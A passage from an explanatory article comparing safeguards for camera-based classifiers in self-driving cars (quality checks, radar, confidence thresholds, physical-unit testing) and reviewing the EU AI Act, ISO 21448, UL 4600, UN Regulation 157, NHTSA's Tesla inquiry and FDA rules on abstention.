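The classifiers never abstained, so this experiment could not show whether people do better with no answer than with a doubtful one. On ImageNet-16H, a similar set of images used by Steyvers and colleagues, people's confidence carried information that the networks lacked. This supports recording a person's judgement before showing them the machine's, as this experiment did. A driver has no time to do that, and may not be looking when a silent yellow symbol appears that requires their judgement.

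### Which safeguard catches which failure

The nearly black photograph, the truck and the slightly blurred zebra need different safeguards, and so does a pedestrian hidden by glare.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check before the model | Dark, blurred or washed-out views | Clear pictures of unfamiliar objects | Refuses pictures the model could read |
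| Second sensor, such as radar | Objects that glare, fog or dust hides from the camera | Details that only a camera records, such as a sign's text | Hardware, and a rule for disagreements |
| Threshold on the model's score | Ambiguous pictures with low scores | Confident errors | Needless refusals, and retuning as conditions change |
| Testing in physical units | Conditions in which the other safeguards fail, before release | Conditions that nobody tested | Time and measured test conditions |

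An image-quality check would reject the nearly black photograph, whatever score the classifier gave it. It would pass the truck because the image is sharp. It may also reject the blurred zebra, and in the Thai clinics that kind of refusal was a burden on people who had to travel.

Running a confidence threshold takes almost no compute, but the truck's score passes it, and fog can make the threshold unsafe without warning. An institution could also misuse the threshold by pretending to be uncertain about people it wants to turn away. A quality check with published limits would make that harder.

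Radar uses much longer waves than visible light, and these pass through fog and dust far better. It can therefore detect a stopped car that the camera does not show and reveal a camera failure even if every score stays high. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as unnecessary, while other developers of self-driving cars add radar or lidar (Newsday, 2026). Fog also scatters lidar's light, so lidar helps less with fog than with glare. Radar gives a coarse picture and can register a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle. When radar and the camera disagree, the system needs a rule for which one to use, and a cautious rule causes needless braking.

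NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The public file doesn't yet include the document, and its title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Combining safeguards works best if they fail for different reasons. If a quality check and a threshold each miss 10% of dangerous frames, together they miss 1% if their failures are independent and 10% if they miss the same frames. Because the quality check and the threshold rely on the same camera, some of their failures will coincide. Radar failures have different physical causes and should coincide less with the camera's, though heavy rain can degrade both sensors.

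Testing in physical units shows a developer where a system's limits are in terms that can be compared with a stopping distance, though it does not prevent individual errors. A developer can use a classification distance of 60 m to decide how fast a car may go, but can't do that with a result such as "severity 3". NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density for each test. A passing result applies only to the conditions tested, and testers can easily leave out glare from a wet road at sunset.

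### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard an answer and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Makers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, and systems must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

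These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The two articles do not apply directly to ordinary cars, but the EU must take such requirements into account when it writes its vehicle-approval rules.

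Neither article mentions a refusal rate or a limit on confident errors. A maker could meet the duty to state accuracy by reporting accuracy on clear photographs alone, unless regulators or later technical standards require more. A system that displays badly calibrated confidence arguably falls short of Article 14, since people cannot interpret its output correctly, but no court has ruled on this.

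ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions work as built but are not good enough, as when low sun blinds a working camera. Engineers have to look for conditions that trigger these hazards, test them, and keep reducing the number of hazardous situations they don't yet know about. The manufacturer chooses the level of remaining risk it will accept and has to justify that choice.

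UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It also lists hazards and pitfalls that the argument must address. It sets no minimum score for perception. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or insurer requires them.

Rules for Level 3 cars include more numerical requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries in Europe and elsewhere use to approve automated lane-keeping, requires the car to detect conditions that shorten its sensing range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or handing back control. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it starts that manoeuvre, except in an emergency.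 In ten seconds the car travels 167 m at 60 km/h and 361 m at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows. The system therefore has to keep driving competently after it requests a takeover. An alert immediately before a crash would not meet that requirement, but the regulation does not govern FSD, which is a Level 2 system on American roads.

NHTSA is pursuing Tesla under the general US law on vehicle defects, which sets no threshold for detecting fog. In medicine, FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a category of retinal diagnostic software with its own conditions. Applicants must measure performance across all the results a device can return and under the expected conditions of use. They may not treat several photographs of one patient as independent without justification, which rules out an easy mistake in calculating refusal rates. The conditions set no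 maximum rate for "insufficient quality" results.

So none of these rules sets a measurable standard for abstention itself. For a car, such a standard would have to specify a visibility level, the minimum time between the warning and the hazard, the share of foggy stretches in which the warning must arrive in time, and the number of false alarms allowed per hour. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for most of the measurements needed to check whether a car meets such a standard, including delays, thresholds, and counts of missed and false detections, but it sets no required values.
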